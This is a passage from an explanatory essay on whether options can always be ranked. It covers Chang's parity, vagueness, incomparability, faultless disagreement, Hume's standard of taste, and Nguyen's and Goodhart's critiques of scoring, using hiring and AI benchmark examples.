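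Chang also describes a philosophy department comparing two applicants, Aye and Bea, on the talent they have shown in their writing so far. The committee studies all their work, collects opinions from around the world, and concludes that neither has shown more talent. It has positive evidence for this conclusion, not just a lack of evidence for a winner. It is fair to ask anyone who thinks the committee must be wrong to explain why careful judges make this mistake so often. But the example leaves out most of the uncertainty in ordinary hiring. The engineering panel has to predict future work, which even good formulas do imperfectly, so ignorance could explain most of its trouble comparing Dev and Gita.

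Another version of the argument doesn't depend on anyone's verdict about a particular pair. Suppose two careers are very different, and one dollar of salary can never turn the worse of them into the better. Adding enough dollars to the first career's salary makes it better than the second, and taking enough away makes it worse. Since no single dollar can move it from worse to better, there must be some salary in between at which it is neither. The careers can't be equally good at that salary either, because then fifty cents more would make the first career better and fifty cents less would make it worse, so a difference of one dollar would turn the worse career into the better.

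### A blurred boundary

Arguments built from tiny steps can reach false conclusions. For example, one more pound never seems to make a person rich, so someone could argue that nobody with a million pounds is rich. Philosophers call this kind of argument a sorites. It fails because "rich" is vague, with borderline cases between the clear ones. If "better" is vague in the same way, Dev and Gita may be a borderline case. It would then be neither true nor false that Gita is better, but the small improvement argument works only if it is false.

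John Broome argues, roughly as follows, that vagueness accounts for all such cases. He imagines Gita improving in tiny steps until clearly better than Dev. If there were a stretch in which it was definitely false that either was better, there should be a blurred stretch just above it, because "better" is vague. There, it would be false that Dev was better, but not false that Gita was. Under Broome's "collapsing principle", that difference is enough to make Gita better. The blurred stretch would therefore vanish, leaving a sharp boundary that a vague word shouldn't have. Broome concludes that the middle is blurred throughout and contains no incommensurable cases.

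The collapsing principle has counterexamples. In one from Dorr and colleagues, a sculptor is partway through soldering a bronze crown onto a statue, and it is neither definitely true nor definitely false that the crown is part of the statue. The statue is certainly no lighter than the original bronze, and it isn't definitely false that it is heavier, so the principle implies that it is heavier. By the same reasoning, the original bronze and the crown together are heavier than the statue. The statue must then include some of the crown but not all of it, which is plainly wrong. Chang objects in *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability* that the principle has little appeal unless the quality being compared comes in measurable units. The statue example suggests that the principle fails even for weight, which comes in such units.

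Vagueness could still be the right explanation without this principle. We already accept that words have borderline cases, so this explanation requires no new relation between options. It can also reproduce the pattern in the small improvement argument. Suppose solving the extra problem raises Gita's coding score from 1.8 to 1.9. Gita-plus then beats Gita with both sets of weights (0.43 against 0.40, and 0.77 against 0.72), but still loses to Dev with equal weights and beats Dev with the other set. We should expect this pattern if "better engineer" is too vague to determine which weights are right.

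Chang replies that people may settle borderline cases arbitrarily, but not these. Suppose Jack and Jill each have to classify Herbert, who is borderline bald, as "bald" or "not bald". They may as well toss a coin, and if they choose differently, they don't really disagree. If they differ over whether Mozart was more creative than Michelangelo, they do disagree, and each can give reasons. The same is true of weights, such as how much originality should count relative to clarity in judging a philosopher. This fits the hiring panel, whose members would not think a coin toss had shown how much coding matters. Chang allows that there may be another kind of vagueness, whose borderline cases are always open to argument, but thinks its defenders would have to explain how it works.

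### The logic of "better"

Dorr and colleagues defend complete rankings by looking at how comparative words work. In their view, if two things can both be assessed for a quality, one must have at least as much of it as the other. The inference "Dev isn't as good as Gita, so Gita is better than Dev" sounds valid, but if the two were incommensurable, the premise would be true and the conclusion false. Other relations don't support such inferences. If a carburettor is not part of a computer, nobody concludes that the computer is part of the carburettor.

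An opponent could answer that speakers assume two things are comparable whenever they use words like "better". Dorr and colleagues test this with two student papers, the first better written but with more mistakes. A teacher could say that even if the first paper is better, it will only get an A−. Nobody would complain that the teacher had assumed the papers were comparable, so speakers don't seem to make that assumption. Dorr and colleagues conclude that apparent gaps in a ranking are borderline cases of vague words. They set aside joined adjectives, as in "more edifying and entertaining", because one book can be more edifying and the other more entertaining.

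Critics can't easily dismiss this evidence as mere grammar, since the small improvement argument also relies on rules about "better" that people accept because they sound right. But in a companion paper, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl use completeness to draw controversial conclusions about preference and choice, and they acknowledge that opponents may see these conclusions as further reasons to reject completeness. Some of their other arguments assume that anything good is better than anything that isn't good. Carlson and Risberg (2024) respond to those arguments in *In defense of value incomparability* and maintain that incomparability is possible. Even if rankings are always complete, the panel still doesn't know whether Dev or Gita comes first.

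### No relation at all

Raz accepts the small improvement argument and concludes that the options are incomparable, meaning that no positive relation holds between them. A positive relation, such as "better than" or "equally good", describes how two things compare. "Not better than" isn't a positive relation because it only rules out one way they could compare.

Part of Raz's case is that some things can't be compared without misunderstanding them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, he imagines someone offering a large sum of money to a person who agrees to leave their spouse for a month. Raz thinks refusing to compare money with companionship is part of what makes a person capable of such a relationship. He doesn't think companionship is simply worth more, because then people who took the money would be acting against reason. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*,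 reports the objection that people who wouldn't sell a friendship might gladly pay for one if they could. If money and friendship were incomparable, the direction of the exchange shouldn't matter. In any case, nobody wrongs Dev by comparing him with Gita, so Raz's argument gives little support to incomparability in hiring.

Elizabeth Anderson's version applies more directly to published rankings. She holds that a comparison with no practical purpose is neither true nor false, and her example is a ranking of all works of art by their intrinsic aesthetic value. The same objection may apply to a list that ranks AI models by how good they are "overall", for no particular use. But as Chang notes, a museum curator who has room for only one of two paintings has a good reason to compare them. The hiring panel also has a good reason to compare its candidates.

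### Parity and rough equality

Chang agrees with Raz that some options are neither better than each other nor equally good, but thinks that many of them are comparable. Chang's main example compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. The "chaining argument" begins with an imaginary sculptor called Talentlessi, who is so bad that Mozart is clearly more creative, which makes the two comparable. Chang then imagines a series of slightly better sculptors, each improved in a single respect, that ends with Michelangelo's equal. Chang claims that a single small change cannot make two very different artists incomparable if they were comparable before. Mozart is therefore comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo. If the small improvement argument has already ruled out better, worse and equally good, the fourth relation, parity, must hold between Mozart and Michelangelo.

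Chang limits this argument to cases in which strength in one respect can make up for weakness in another. Suppose one outcome gives you a well-being of 10 and me 9, another gives you 9 and me 10, and nobody can weigh your well-being against mine, so neither outcome is better. If your 9 rises to 10, the second outcome becomes better, because it is now as good for you and better for me. Here one small change turns incomparable options into comparable ones. A firm uses this kind of rule if it calls an AI model better only when the model does at least as well on every test and better on at least one. The hiring panel instead adds up scores, so a good interview can make up for weak code.

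Elson (2014) argues in *Heaps and Chains* that the chaining argument may be a sorites like the one about the rich man. Some sculptors might be incomparable with Mozart, and the boundary of that group might be vague. Nobody could then point to the step at which sculptors became incomparable, so Chang's claim about small changes would seem true even though it was false. Chang's reply about coin tosses doesn't help, because Elson isn't saying that Michelangelo is a borderline case. If the boundary is sharp instead, Chang's claim amounts to denying that the boundary exists, and the chain gives no further reason to agree. Elson's argument doesn't show that parity is impossible, as Elson admits, but it removes a central argument for preferring parity to Raz's view.

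Derek Parfit proposed something similar, called rough equality. In his example, judges of a literary prize find that neither the First Poet nor the Novelist is worse than the other. The Second Poet is slightly better than the First, but the judges need not rank the Second Poet above the Novelist. Parfit thought comparisons between such different writers are imprecise in themselves, and would be even if the judges knew everything. "Roughly equal" doesn't mean the difference is small or unimportant. Chang interprets Parfit as loosening the usual three relations rather than adding a fourth, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds his notion too elusive to say exactly how it differs from parity.

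### What a single score implies

Chang points out that parity is possible only if values don't have to compare the way real numbers do. Anyone who ranks options by a single score assumes that they do. So whether Dev's higher total with equal weights is a mistake depends on which explanation is right.

| Explanation | How to understand Dev's higher total |
|---|---|
| Ignorance | An estimate of a real ranking, which better evidence could improve |
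| Vagueness, including the version that Dorr and colleagues defend | One acceptable way to make "better engineer" precise, among others that favour Gita |
| Rough equality | Too precise: neither candidate is worse |
| Parity | False: the candidates are comparable, but Dev is not better |
| Incomparability | False: no positive relation holds between them |

Calling the result a tie doesn't solve the problem, because Gita-plus would then have to be better than Dev. Error bars don't solve it either, because they show how uncertain a score is and narrow as testers add questions. Suppose one AI model gives customers more accurate answers and another writes kinder ones. If the two are on a par, a longer test will measure each total more precisely and may show a clear gap between the totals, but neither model will be better overall.

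None of these views implies that scores are useless. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, although one wrote music and the other carves stone. Chang thinks that a very poor example of one kind can almost always be compared with an excellent example of another. A hiring score could therefore be right about most pairs among 200 applicants and wrong about a few pairs near the top. Unfortunately, those are the pairs that matter most to the panel. (It could publish a partial ranking, which deliberately leaves some pairs unranked.)

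### Choosing anyway

The panel will hire somebody, but its choice won't necessarily reveal which candidate it ranks higher, because people also choose when they think neither option is better. A shopper who takes one of two identical tins of soup doesn't think it is better than the other. Chang follows Edna Ullman-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser in calling this "picking", and uses "plumping" for an arbitrary choice between options that can't be compared. An observer who sees only that the panel hired Dev can't tell whether it judged him better, picked him or plumped for him.

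Repeated choices reveal more, but they may count against a ranking. Suppose the panel always chooses Gita-plus over Gita, but chooses Dev half the time when he is compared with either of them. If an even split means a tie, no single set of scores fits these choices, because Dev's score would have to equal both Gita's and Gita-plus's higher score. This wouldn't prove incommensurability, since inconsistent judges might produce a similar record by chance, but it does show that choices need not reveal a complete ranking.

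Consistent choices don't prove that someone has ranked the options either. A musician who can't rank law against music might switch to a legal career slightly worse than the one she originally turned down, and then to a musical career slightly worse than her first. Each switch may seem reasonable, but if she then pays to return to her first career, she ends up where she started with less money. Most people would avoid this, but they may do so without having ranked the careers beforehand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Broome's view that someone who chooses law over music has also decided against worse musical careers, and should stick to that decision unless they disown it. The ranking an observer infers from their later choices may therefore result from the first choice.

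### What can justify the choice

If a choice is justified only when the chosen option is at least as good as every other, the panel can't justify hiring either Dev or Gita while they are incommensurable. A weaker standard, which Amartya Sen calls maximization, requires only that no other option is better. Under that standard the panel may hire either of them, but not Finn, who did worse than Dev on every criterion.

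Chang rejects the weaker standard for options that are truly incomparable. If two candidates don't compare at all in the respects that matter, the fact that neither is worse gives no reason to choose either. Chang requires some positive relation between them, but counts parity as one. The dispute between parity and incomparability therefore matters in practice, because on Chang's view a panel can justify a choice between candidates who are on a par, but not between incomparable ones. Michael Slote and others think it can be reasonable to choose an option because it is good enough, even when a better one is available. On that view, the panel could decide in advance what the job requires and hire someone who meets those requirements.

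On Wlodek Rabinowicz's account, one option is better than another if it would be unreasonable not to prefer it, and two are on a par if it would be reasonable to prefer either. Dorr and colleagues reject this analysis, but it would explain how two panel members could reasonably prefer different candidates. Chang adds that a person can create a new reason for choosing an option by committing to it. A firm that commits to Dev and plans its training around him has a reason to stay with him that it lacked when it compared the two applications.

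Choices under risk are harder. The panel would face a puzzle described by Caspar Hare if it had to choose between two recruitment agencies that used the same coin toss to decide whom to send. The first agency will send Gita-plus on heads and a slightly improved Dev on tails, while the second will send the original Dev on heads and the original Gita on tails. The first seems the obvious choice because it is certain to send an improved candidate. But whichever way the coin lands, that candidate is not better than the one the second agency would send. Hare would choose the first agency, but philosophers disagree.

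The panel can also change what it is comparing the candidates for. Chang notes that this is often rational when the original consideration makes a choice difficult. If the team has just lost its best coder, the panel might ask who would best fill that gap, and Gita would clearly be the better choice. This would justify hiring her, but it wouldn't show that she was the better engineer overall.

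## The view that "best" depends on who is asking and why

A panel that has just lost its best coder has a good reason to hire Gita. Another panel, whose engineers write excellent code but barely speak to each other, may have an equally good reason to hire Dev, who did much better in the interview. Some people conclude that "who is the better engineer?" has no answer until someone specifies a purpose, a set of weights or a person whose opinion counts. This view differs from the claim that Dev and Gita are on a par, because each panel may have a complete ranking of its own.

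### Purposes, weights and tastes

People can rank the same options differently because they want them for different purposes. Python may be the best language for an analysis that someone will run once, and Rust for a service that handles thousands of payments a second. The best first engineer for a start-up, who has to do a bit of everything, may be a poor choice as the fiftieth. A town in debt may need a mayor who is a good accountant, while a flooded town may need one who is a good organiser.

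People who seem to disagree in these cases may not be disagreeing. *Two Kinds of Subjectivity* (Kennedy 2012) describes two diners who don't know they have different menus. One says the tripe is next, the other says it isn't, and each is right about her own menu.

People who share a purpose may still weigh the criteria differently. Two panel members can accept all of Dev's and Gita's scores and disagree about whom to hire. Suppose coding gets a share *w* of the total weight, and the interview and job knowledge split the rest equally. Gita's total is then 2.1*w* − 0.3 and Dev's is 0.9 − 0.6*w*, so Gita scores higher if *w* is more than about 0.44. Two teams may likewise agree that Rust runs faster and Python is easier to read, but choose different languages. Two voters who both want more houses and lower taxes may agree that one candidate would build more and the other would cut taxes further,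 but vote differently.

Some disagreements about weights have an answer. If the panel members care only about an engineer's later performance ratings, they could use records of past hires to find which weights best predict those ratings, and one of the members may be mistaken. They can't use those records to decide how much good code matters compared with a friendly team.

Tastes can differ without anyone weighing criteria. Python marks the structure of a program by indentation, which some programmers enjoy and others find irritating. One interviewer warms to a candidate's dry humour and another doesn't. Some voters like a blunt politician whom others can't bear to listen to. People can give reasons for such reactions, but they rarely arrive at them by adding up scores. (Whether an interviewer's liking for someone should count in hiring is a separate question.)

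### Disagreement without a mistake

Kölbel's *Faultless Disagreement* defines a faultless disagreement as one in which one person believes something, another believes the opposite, and neither has made a mistake. In his example, Olivia thinks Matisse is better than Picasso and Felicity thinks Picasso is better. Both know the paintings well and have thought about them carefully, and there may be nothing either could learn that ought to change her mind. Kölbel doesn't claim that all disputes about taste are faultless, since someone who thinks one film star is prettier than another may have forgotten what the other looked like.

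A short argument seems to prove that faultless disagreement is impossible. Suppose Olivia thinks Matisse is better and Felicity thinks he isn't. If he is better, Felicity believes something untrue, and if he isn't, Olivia does. Believing something untrue is a mistake, so one of them has made a mistake.

Realists accept this argument and say that one of the two is wrong, even if nobody can find out which. Kölbel objects that this ignores a common distinction. People who disagree about how many others are in the room assume that one of them has miscounted, but people who disagree about whether sardines are tasty don't assume that either is mistaken. A milder realist could say that both women reached their views flawlessly, although one view is false. Kölbel finds it puzzling that a flawless method could mislead someone who had all the evidence. *Faultless Disagreement and Aesthetic Realism*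 (Schafer, 2011) defends realism and argues that it is compatible with the kind of faultless disagreement people have about taste.

Another response is that Olivia and Felicity don't really disagree, because "Matisse is better" just means "I prefer Matisse". Kölbel replies with the case of someone who believes on Monday that Matisse is better, studies more paintings on Tuesday, and no longer believes it on Wednesday. That person can say that their Monday belief was false, even though they did prefer Matisse on Monday. Similarly, an interviewer who says "I was wrong about Gita" seems to mean more than "I used to like her less".

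Kölbel proposes that truth is relative to a perspective. The claim that Matisse is better can be true from Olivia's perspective and false from Felicity's, and people are mistaken only if they believe something untrue from their own perspective. On objective matters, such as the number of chairs in a room, the rules for forming beliefs do not allow perspectives to differ. Kölbel agrees that people benefit from treating disagreement as a sign of error, because it leads them to argue and share what they know, but he thinks it would be crazy to do this for every subject.

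This solution has a drawback. According to *Disagreement, Relativism and Doxastic Revision*, a disagreement that is faultless in this sense never rationally requires either person to revise their belief. But an interviewer who learns that an experienced colleague disagrees about a candidate has some reason to think again. If so, verdicts on candidates are not purely matters of taste.

### Two kinds of subjectivity

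Kennedy distinguishes subjectivity about where to draw a line from subjectivity about a thing's qualities. Two people who know a woman's exact height can still disagree about whether she is tall, because they draw the line in different places. If they disagree about which of two women is taller, one of them is wrong. But two people can disagree about whether tripe is tastier than haggis without either being wrong, even though neither has to decide how good a dish must be to count as tasty. Ranking programming languages therefore avoids the question of which ones count as "fast", but it doesn't make "more pleasant to use" any less subjective.

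Many words have both an objective and a subjective sense. Food scientists who disagree about which of two cakes is heavier can weigh them, but food critics may be talking about how heavy the cakes feel to eat. The flight from Chicago to Hong Kong takes about two and a half hours longer than the one to Tokyo, but the Tokyo flight may feel longer to someone who flies there in economy and to Hong Kong in first class. A programming language can also be "simpler" in either sense. A researcher can count the rules in a language's grammar, but a language with few rules may feel complicated to use.

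Kennedy uses the verb "find" to identify the subjective sense. "I find this dish tastier" sounds natural, while "I find Anna taller than Berta" sounds odd. But the contrast may be weaker than it seems to linguists. In a pilot study reported in *Multidimensionality, subjectivity and scales*, Solt (2015) asked about two dozen people to rate such sentences from 1 (completely acceptable) to 7 (completely unacceptable). Sentences with "tastier" averaged 1.79 and those with "taller" averaged 2.54, so even the sentences with "taller" were fairly acceptable.

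### Which comparisons people treat as factual

Solt (2018), in *Multidimensionality, Subjectivity and Scales*, tested which comparisons ordinary speakers regard as matters of fact. Ninety-one native English speakers in the United States read short dialogues online. In one, a speaker says that Tommy's shirt is dirtier than Billy's, and another replies that Billy's is dirtier. Participants had to say whether one of the two speakers must be wrong or whether the question was a matter of opinion. The dialogues covered 35 adjectives in five grammatical classes. Each participant saw 8 to 12 of these dialogues, mixed with 12 others about plain facts or opinions. The answers fell into three groups:

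| Kind of quality | Comparatives | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Has units or percentages | taller, older, more expensive, fuller | Almost all "fact" |
| Physical, with no everyday unit | wetter, straighter, sharper, dirtier, saltier | Mixed |
| Value, taste or feeling | better, worse, tastier, more beautiful, more intelligent, happier | Almost all "opinion" |

Solt attributes the "fact" answers to measurement, since ranking things by number gives everyone the same order. She attributes the other answers to two separate sources.

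One is multidimensionality, meaning that a quality depends on several others. Suppose one shirt is clean except for a grass stain, and another is slightly dingy all over. Which is dirtier depends on what the shirts are for and which kinds of dirt matter. Solt's formula for dirtiness multiplies the amount of each kind of dirt by a weight, adds the results, and divides the sum by the size of the shirt. A person can be unsure about the weights, so even one person's ranking can vary. In other cases the weights hardly matter. A shirt covered in oil stains is dirtier than one with a few smudges near the hem, just as Dev beats Finn with any weights because he did better on every criterion. Participants may have given different answers about "dirtier" because they imagined different pairs of shirts.

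The other source is dependence on a judge. Words like "tasty" and "beautiful" express someone's experience or evaluation. Colour and balance may be reasons for calling a painting beautiful, but in Solt's view its beauty isn't a sum of such things. She cites the philosopher R. M. Hare, who argued that "good" doesn't mean "large, red and juicy", even though a good strawberry may be all three. People use the word to commend things, and they commend a car on different grounds. Solt also notes that "in what respect?" is a natural response to hearing that one patient is healthier than another, while "what makes you say that?" sounds better when someone says the chili is tastier than the soup. Tastes can vary without formal limit, so Solt predicts that people will always treat comparisons with words like "tasty" as matters of opinion.

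The results fit this account, but Solt acknowledges that they are not direct evidence for two separate sources. The answers for "more intelligent" are a problem for the account. Intelligence seems to have several components, as health does, so the answers should have been mixed, but almost everyone chose "opinion".

"Better" is also hard to classify. Solt groups it with the judge-dependent words because calling something good expresses a value judgement. But in another part of the pilot study, people accepted "good in every respect" more readily than "tasty in every respect" (2.54 against 3.67, where lower is more acceptable). This suggests they can divide goodness into parts more easily than tastiness. The dialogue about "better" compared two bikes without saying whether they were for racing or carrying shopping. People who answered "opinion" could have been thinking of different purposes,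 tastes or ways of weighting the bikes' qualities.

Kaiser and Rudin, in *Arguing with experts*, doubt that tests like this reveal a fixed property of words. They asked 84 English speakers to rate disagreements about wine, beer, paintings and films on a six-point scale, from "one of the two people is wrong" to "both people can be right". Each disagreement was either between two experts or between an expert and a non-expert. People who trusted wine experts more than ordinary drinkers were more inclined to say that one person was wrong about wine, especially when an expert contradicted a non-expert. Those who trusted art experts were more inclined to say so about paintings, whoever was speaking. Kaiser and Rudin found no clear effects for beer or films. In an earlier study, they had found that people were more inclined to say someone was wrong in a disagreement about whether chocolate is delicious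 than in one about blue cheese, which many people dislike.

The answers in Solt's experiment may therefore depend on the bikes and the speakers as well as on the meaning of "better". People could also be wrong to regard a disagreement as faultless. On all four of Kaiser and Rudin's subjects, most participants thought everyone's opinion was equally valid. The minority who trusted experts more agreed with David Hume.

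### Hume's practised judges

In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), Hume observes that people accept the proverb that there is no disputing about tastes only when the works being compared are close in quality. Anyone who thought the minor poet John Ogilby equal to Milton, he says, would seem as foolish as someone who thought a molehill as high as Tenerife. Hume also thought it absurd to rank John Bunyan with the essayist Joseph Addison, but many readers today would put Bunyan first, so even a verdict that seems obvious can change.

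Hume retells a story from *Don Quixote* to explain how one person can judge better than another. Two men taste wine from a barrel and call it good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until the barrel is emptied and an old key on a leather thong turns up at the bottom. Hume thinks beauty is a feeling in the person, not a quality of the object, but that objects have qualities that tend to produce this feeling, and some people are better at detecting them. He says the best critics have good sense, fine perception, practice, experience of comparing many works, and freedom from prejudice, and he takes their joint verdict as the standard of taste. As *The Chief Business of the True Judges in Hume's Standard of Taste* points out, he also offers general rules of art as a standard. The two standards are a little like a panel of examiners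 and a written marking scheme.

Some critics accuse Hume of arguing in a circle, because we can't recognise good judges by their love of good books and also define good books as the ones good judges love. Hume replies that whether someone has good sense or is free from prejudice is a question of fact. In the story, the key also provides an independent check on the two men's judgement. Poems rarely have such a check, so Hume relies on the test of time. Homer pleased readers in ancient Athens and Rome, and still pleased them in eighteenth-century Paris and London, despite differences in government, religion and language. This is some evidence of quality, although part of the agreement may come from schools that kept teaching Homer.

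Hume accepts that some of the variation is blameless. He thinks a work should be judged by its purpose, so a speech should persuade and a history should instruct. He also allows for differences of temperament, age and culture. A reader's favourite author may be Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and no standard can show which preference is right. Hume and Kölbel therefore agree that only some disagreements are faultless, but Hume expects many more disagreements to disappear once the judges are experienced and unprejudiced.

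### What different patterns of agreement would show

Researchers could test this view by asking many people to rank the same ten programming languages. If most of the disagreement disappears when people are told that the language is for a payments service, they had been thinking of different purposes. If people agree about each language's speed and readability but not about the overall order, they are probably weighting those qualities differently, and should agree once everyone uses the same weights. If experienced programmers still disagree when the purpose and weights are fixed, and each gives the same ranking again a month later, differences in taste become a good explanation. Without the second ranking, the researchers might mistake random variation in the rankings for differences in taste.

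If Hume is right, judges should agree more as they gain practice, and when they don't know who made the thing they are judging. Groups of experts who trained separately should reach similar verdicts. The evidence would be stronger still if a later discovery confirmed their judgements, as the key in the barrel did, for example if experienced programmers disliked a piece of code that later turned out to contain a serious fault. Agreement among people who trained at the same company is weaker evidence, because they may have learned the same prejudices. Disagreement among beginners is weak evidence against Hume, since he expects beginners to judge badly.

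### Conditional answers and recorded tastes

If rankings differ because of purposes or weights, the people who build a benchmark can state the ones they used, so that the result applies to anyone who shares them. For example, the hiring panel could report that, if the other two criteria count equally, Gita is the better candidate for anyone who gives coding more than about 44% of the weight, and Dev is better for anyone who gives it less. Panel members who want to hire different people can both accept this report if they accept the scores. A programming benchmark can specify that it tests a payments service with a certain amount of traffic, and a website that compares election candidates can let each voter decide how much housing and taxes should count. People still have to check that the stated purpose and weights match their own.

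If rankings differ because of taste, stating the purpose and weights won't remove the disagreement. A benchmark can then only show what the people surveyed prefer. If 350 of the 500 customers a firm surveyed preferred model A's replies, the result may help predict what similar customers will like, so readers need to know who the 500 were and how the firm chose them.

An overall figure can also hide a split between groups. Suppose half of a firm's customers strongly prefer short replies and the other half prefer long ones just as strongly. If one AI model writes short replies and another writes long ones, the two will tie overall, although no customer thinks they are equally good. The firm would learn more from separate results for the two groups, and could then use a different model for each. A hiring panel with one post to fill can't do the same, because every group gets the same candidate.

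## The view that scores lose or change what they measure

When a hiring panel states its purpose and weights, people can understand its scores better, but the next round of applicants also learns what to practise, so next year's scores may mean something different. This is one of several reasons to think that scoring can damage a real quality that good judges can recognise. Critics who hold this view may think that Gita is plainly a better engineer than Dev and that her last manager knows it, but that a points system would miss this or lead engineers to work in a worse way. They don't have to say that the two are on a par or that the choice between them is a matter of taste.

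### Numbers made for strangers

The historian Theodore Porter, who wrote *Trust in Numbers*, describes information as communication between people who don't know each other and so share no background. Nguyen, a philosophy professor, builds on this in *The Limits of Data*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology. He gives every student essay a letter grade and several paragraphs of comments. He fits the comments to the student, so an essay that tries to be original gets comments on its originality, and a future journalist gets comments on style. A dean or an employer couldn't do much with thousands of such comments, but they can use the grades, because every teacher records them on the same scale and anyone can average them.

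An institution that wants to compare people in many places needs every assessor to record the same thing in the same way, so assessors leave out whatever depends on knowing the particular case. The resulting numbers are easy to add up, but a distant reader can't recover what the assessors left out. For example, an interviewer on the panel may notice that Dev took care not to blame a junior colleague when explaining a past system failure, and then write down "4". The other panel members can ask the interviewer what the 4 was for, but a head office comparing applicants from six cities has only the number.

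Porter's example is land measurement. A "hide" was once the amount of land needed to support an average family, so an assessor had to know about the soil, the fish in the river and what happened in a drought year. To measure acres, an assessor needs only measuring equipment. Officials far away could check acres but not hides, and societies tended to switch to acres as their governments became more centralised. The acre is more reliable, but it's less useful to someone who wants to know whether a farm will feed a family.

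Categories lose information in a similar way. Nguyen takes an example from Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star's study of the international classification of diseases, which officials use to record causes of death. The classification has separate entries for falls from a chair, a bed, a wheelchair, a commode and playground equipment, but only two for falls in the natural world, one for falls from a cliff and one for all others. Someone studying farm accidents can't use these entries to tell falls from haystacks apart from falls from trees, however many records they collect.

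None of this makes the numbers wrong. In the United States, it is illegal to drive with a blood alcohol level of 0.08% or higher, although some people are impaired below that level and others are not impaired above it. Nguyen accepts the reason for the rule: anyone with a breathalyser gets about the same result. He objects when people forget that they chose the number because it gave consistent results.

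### Knowledge that its holder can't state

Some of what a good judge knows is left off the scoring sheet because the judge can't put it into words. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) describes things "that we know but cannot tell", such as how to ride a bicycle or swim.

Polanyi explains this by distinguishing two kinds of awareness. People attend to some things directly and rely on other things to do so. They can describe what they attend to, but they may be unsure of what they rely on, or not know it at all. Polanyi adds that when someone focuses entirely on a detail they had been relying on, it loses the meaning it had as part of the whole.

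This causes two problems for anyone writing a rubric, a list of criteria for marking work. Imagine a senior engineer who reads a program and can tell that it will be painful to change. When asked why, she mentions that its functions are too long, so the rubric gives marks for short functions. But it leaves out the details she relied on without noticing. Using the rubric also means checking details one at a time, and she may then lose the overall impression that made her a good judge.

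Polanyi gives good reason to expect a rubric to be incomplete when its author has only asked experts what they look for, but people sometimes take more from his argument than it shows. Even if an expert can't say how she judges, someone else may be able to work it out. In Einhorn's study, for example, doctors recorded features of biopsies that predicted survival, although their own overall ratings did not. A score also doesn't have to come from a rubric. The engineer could give the whole program 3 out of 10, which would reflect her tacit knowledge but not her reasons.

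### People adjust to the score

Both of these losses would occur even if nobody cared about the result, but other problems arise because people do. Goodhart's law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in the 1970s that statistical patterns in monetary policy tended to break down once officials relied on them for control. In the same decade, the American psychologist Donald Campbell argued more broadly that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it was supposed to monitor. Goodhart's law is about a measure becoming uninformative, while Campbell's law adds that the work itself can get worse.

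Nguyen's example of the second kind is Charity Navigator, a website that for years rated charities largely by how little they spent on overheads. Buying water purifiers for a poor region counted as spending on the cause. Hiring an expert in waterborne bacteria, or building a database to check whether the purifiers still worked, counted as overhead and lowered the rating. A charity could therefore improve its rating by doing its job less well, even if it reported its spending truthfully.

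Even a score that is accurate for nearly everyone can lead to a bad choice if the few exceptions get the highest scores. For example, 100 applicants might take a coding exercise marked out of 10. For 95 of them, the score equals their true skill. The other five have memorised solutions to common exercises, which adds 5 points to their scores.

| Applicants | Number | True skill | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
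| Strong | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Fair | 40 | 6 | 6 |
| Weak | 45 | 3 | 3 |
| Drilled | 5 | 4 | 9 |

Across all 100 applicants, score and skill correlate at about .84, twice the average figure for structured interviews. The applicants' average skill is 4.75. That average rises to 6.18 if the panel keeps the 55 highest scorers and to 6.67 if it keeps the top 15. If it keeps only the top five, the average drops to 4, so the panel would have done better, on average, to choose applicants at random.

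Ordinary chance errors don't have this effect. When skill and error both follow a bell curve, a stricter cut still raises the expected skill of the people selected, although by less than their scores suggest. With a correlation of .44, an applicant whose score is two standard deviations above average is likely to be only about 0.9 above average in skill. For the result to reverse, there have to be large errors concentrated among the top scorers, and drilling produces errors like that. The panel could use the exercise to cut 100 applicants to 15 and then choose among those by some other method. (Developers of AI models can also train towards a public benchmark, or tune a model to win votes on a leaderboard.)

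Drilled applicants know they are better at the exercise than at the job. In value capture, people lose sight of that difference because the score has replaced their own values. Nguyen distinguishes this from responding to an incentive in *Scoring systems, games, and value capture*, a podcast from the Tanner Humanities Center. Someone who works for money to support a family and make art is responding to an incentive, and can still ask whether the job is worth it. Someone who now cares only about the money has no other values left to judge that by. A person can likewise wear a step counter for a month to see whether it improves their health and stop if it doesn't, but someone whose goal has become the steps themselves won't think to ask whether to stop.

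Nguyen says this happened to him. According to *The Score*, a 99% Invisible podcast episode about his work, he entered philosophy because large questions attracted him, but he gradually came to assume that success meant publishing in highly ranked journals. Everybody talked in terms of rankings, though he was never told to care about them. He became so bored with his own writing that he nearly left the profession.

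### Why scoring works in games

Nguyen's book *The Score*, published in January 2026, starts from the question of why mechanical scoring brings so much joy in games but drains the life out of public institutions (p. 22, cited in Henderson, *The games we want to be playing*). Nguyen argues that the crudeness of institutional scores doesn't explain the difference, because game scores are just as crude. A board game may give one point for a cow and two for a gold piece, whatever the cow is like.

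Nguyen's own answer starts with the philosopher Bernard Suits, who defined playing a game as voluntarily taking on unnecessary obstacles. A marathon runner could reach the finish line by taxi but chooses to run. The runner's goal during the race is to cross the line, but their purpose in running may be the effort, the company or a clear head. In what Nguyen calls "striving play", the player temporarily adopts the wish to win because it makes the struggle absorbing. A climber who fails on every rock all day can still get what they came for. The score doesn't need to measure anything valuable, because it serves to shape an activity that the player values for other reasons.

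Players can also leave a game they dislike or agree with friends to change its rules. A student can't opt out of a grade average, and an employee who ignores performance targets may lose the job. Designers also adjust game scores to make play enjoyable, as Nguyen told IFLScience, while nobody adjusts large-scale metrics for that purpose. So when companies add points and levels to ordinary work, they copy the scoring without the freedom that made it enjoyable in games.

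Boing Boing's *Games matter because games don't matter, says a philosopher* (2026) reports that David Runciman, reviewing the book in the London Review of Books, finds this split between liberating games and oppressive metrics too binary. Some cases do fall in between, such as Nguyen's own example in the podcast of a young person whose only way out of poverty is basketball. Nguyen says that what matters is how much control people have over what they do. That makes the difference a matter of degree, which seems right.

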